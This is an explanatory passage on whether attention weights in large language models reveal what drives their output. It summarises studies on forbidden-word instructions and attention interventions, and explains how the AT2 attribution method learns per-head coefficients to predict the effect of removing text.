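A large language model can give an instruction almost the same attention whether it obeys or disobeys. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word. When the model was most inclined to say the word anyway, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 if the model disobeyed and 0.012 if it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. Lines drawn from these averages couldn't show whether the instruction had worked, although averaging over all heads and layers may have hidden differences in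 a few heads.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the debate as unresolved and notes that most early studies tested encoder models on classification. Its experiments use language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They move 16% to 24% of the attention, confirm that the weights have shifted, and then check whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Confirming the shift matters because an edit that hardly alters the weights would also leave the output unchanged, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that attention is irrelevant.

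Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, take a more practical approach. They define a piece of text as influential if removing it would substantially change what the model writes, and they use attention to predict that effect. Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head. The score of a piece of text $s$ is

$$w(s) = \sum_{h} \theta_h A_h(s)$$

where $A_h(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to $s$ while the model writes the passage in question, and $\theta_h$ is the head's learned coefficient.

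AT2 learns the coefficients from 2,000 examples. For each example, it blocks the model's access to random parts of the text 32 times. It then adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict how much the probability of the original output changes. This training requires about 64,000 runs of the model but happens only once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

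In an invented example, one head gives "21" a weight of 0.6 and "yard" 0.1, while another gives "21" 0.1 and "yard" 0.8. A plain average ranks "yard" first, with 0.45 against 0.35 for "21". If AT2 has learned coefficients of 1 for the first head and 0.05 for the second, "21" ranks first, with a score of about 0.61 against 0.14 for "yard".

This resembles a real example in which the language model Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the lengths of an American football player's field goals. AT2 gave high scores to tokens related to the model's statement, while the plain average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

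Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 by removing the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 beat both plain averaging and a gradient method, and performed about as well as methods that need at least 32 extra model runs per answer. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging worked badly. In another experiment, keeping only the passages AT2 ranked highest improved the models' answers to questions that require combining facts from two passages.

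These results show that attention weights can hold enough information to predict the effect of removing text, even when their average is misleading. However, AT2 is tested on the same kind of removal that it learned to predict, and its score is a simple sum. If two sentences both contain the answer, the model's output may change only when both are removed, and a sum of separate scores can't represent that exactly. A sentence may also influence the model's answer without justifying it.

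The scores could replace attention weights in a line drawing, with thickness showing the predicted effect of removing each word. Some scores may be negative, because coefficients can be negative. The designer would then need a second colour for words whose removal is predicted to make the output more probable.
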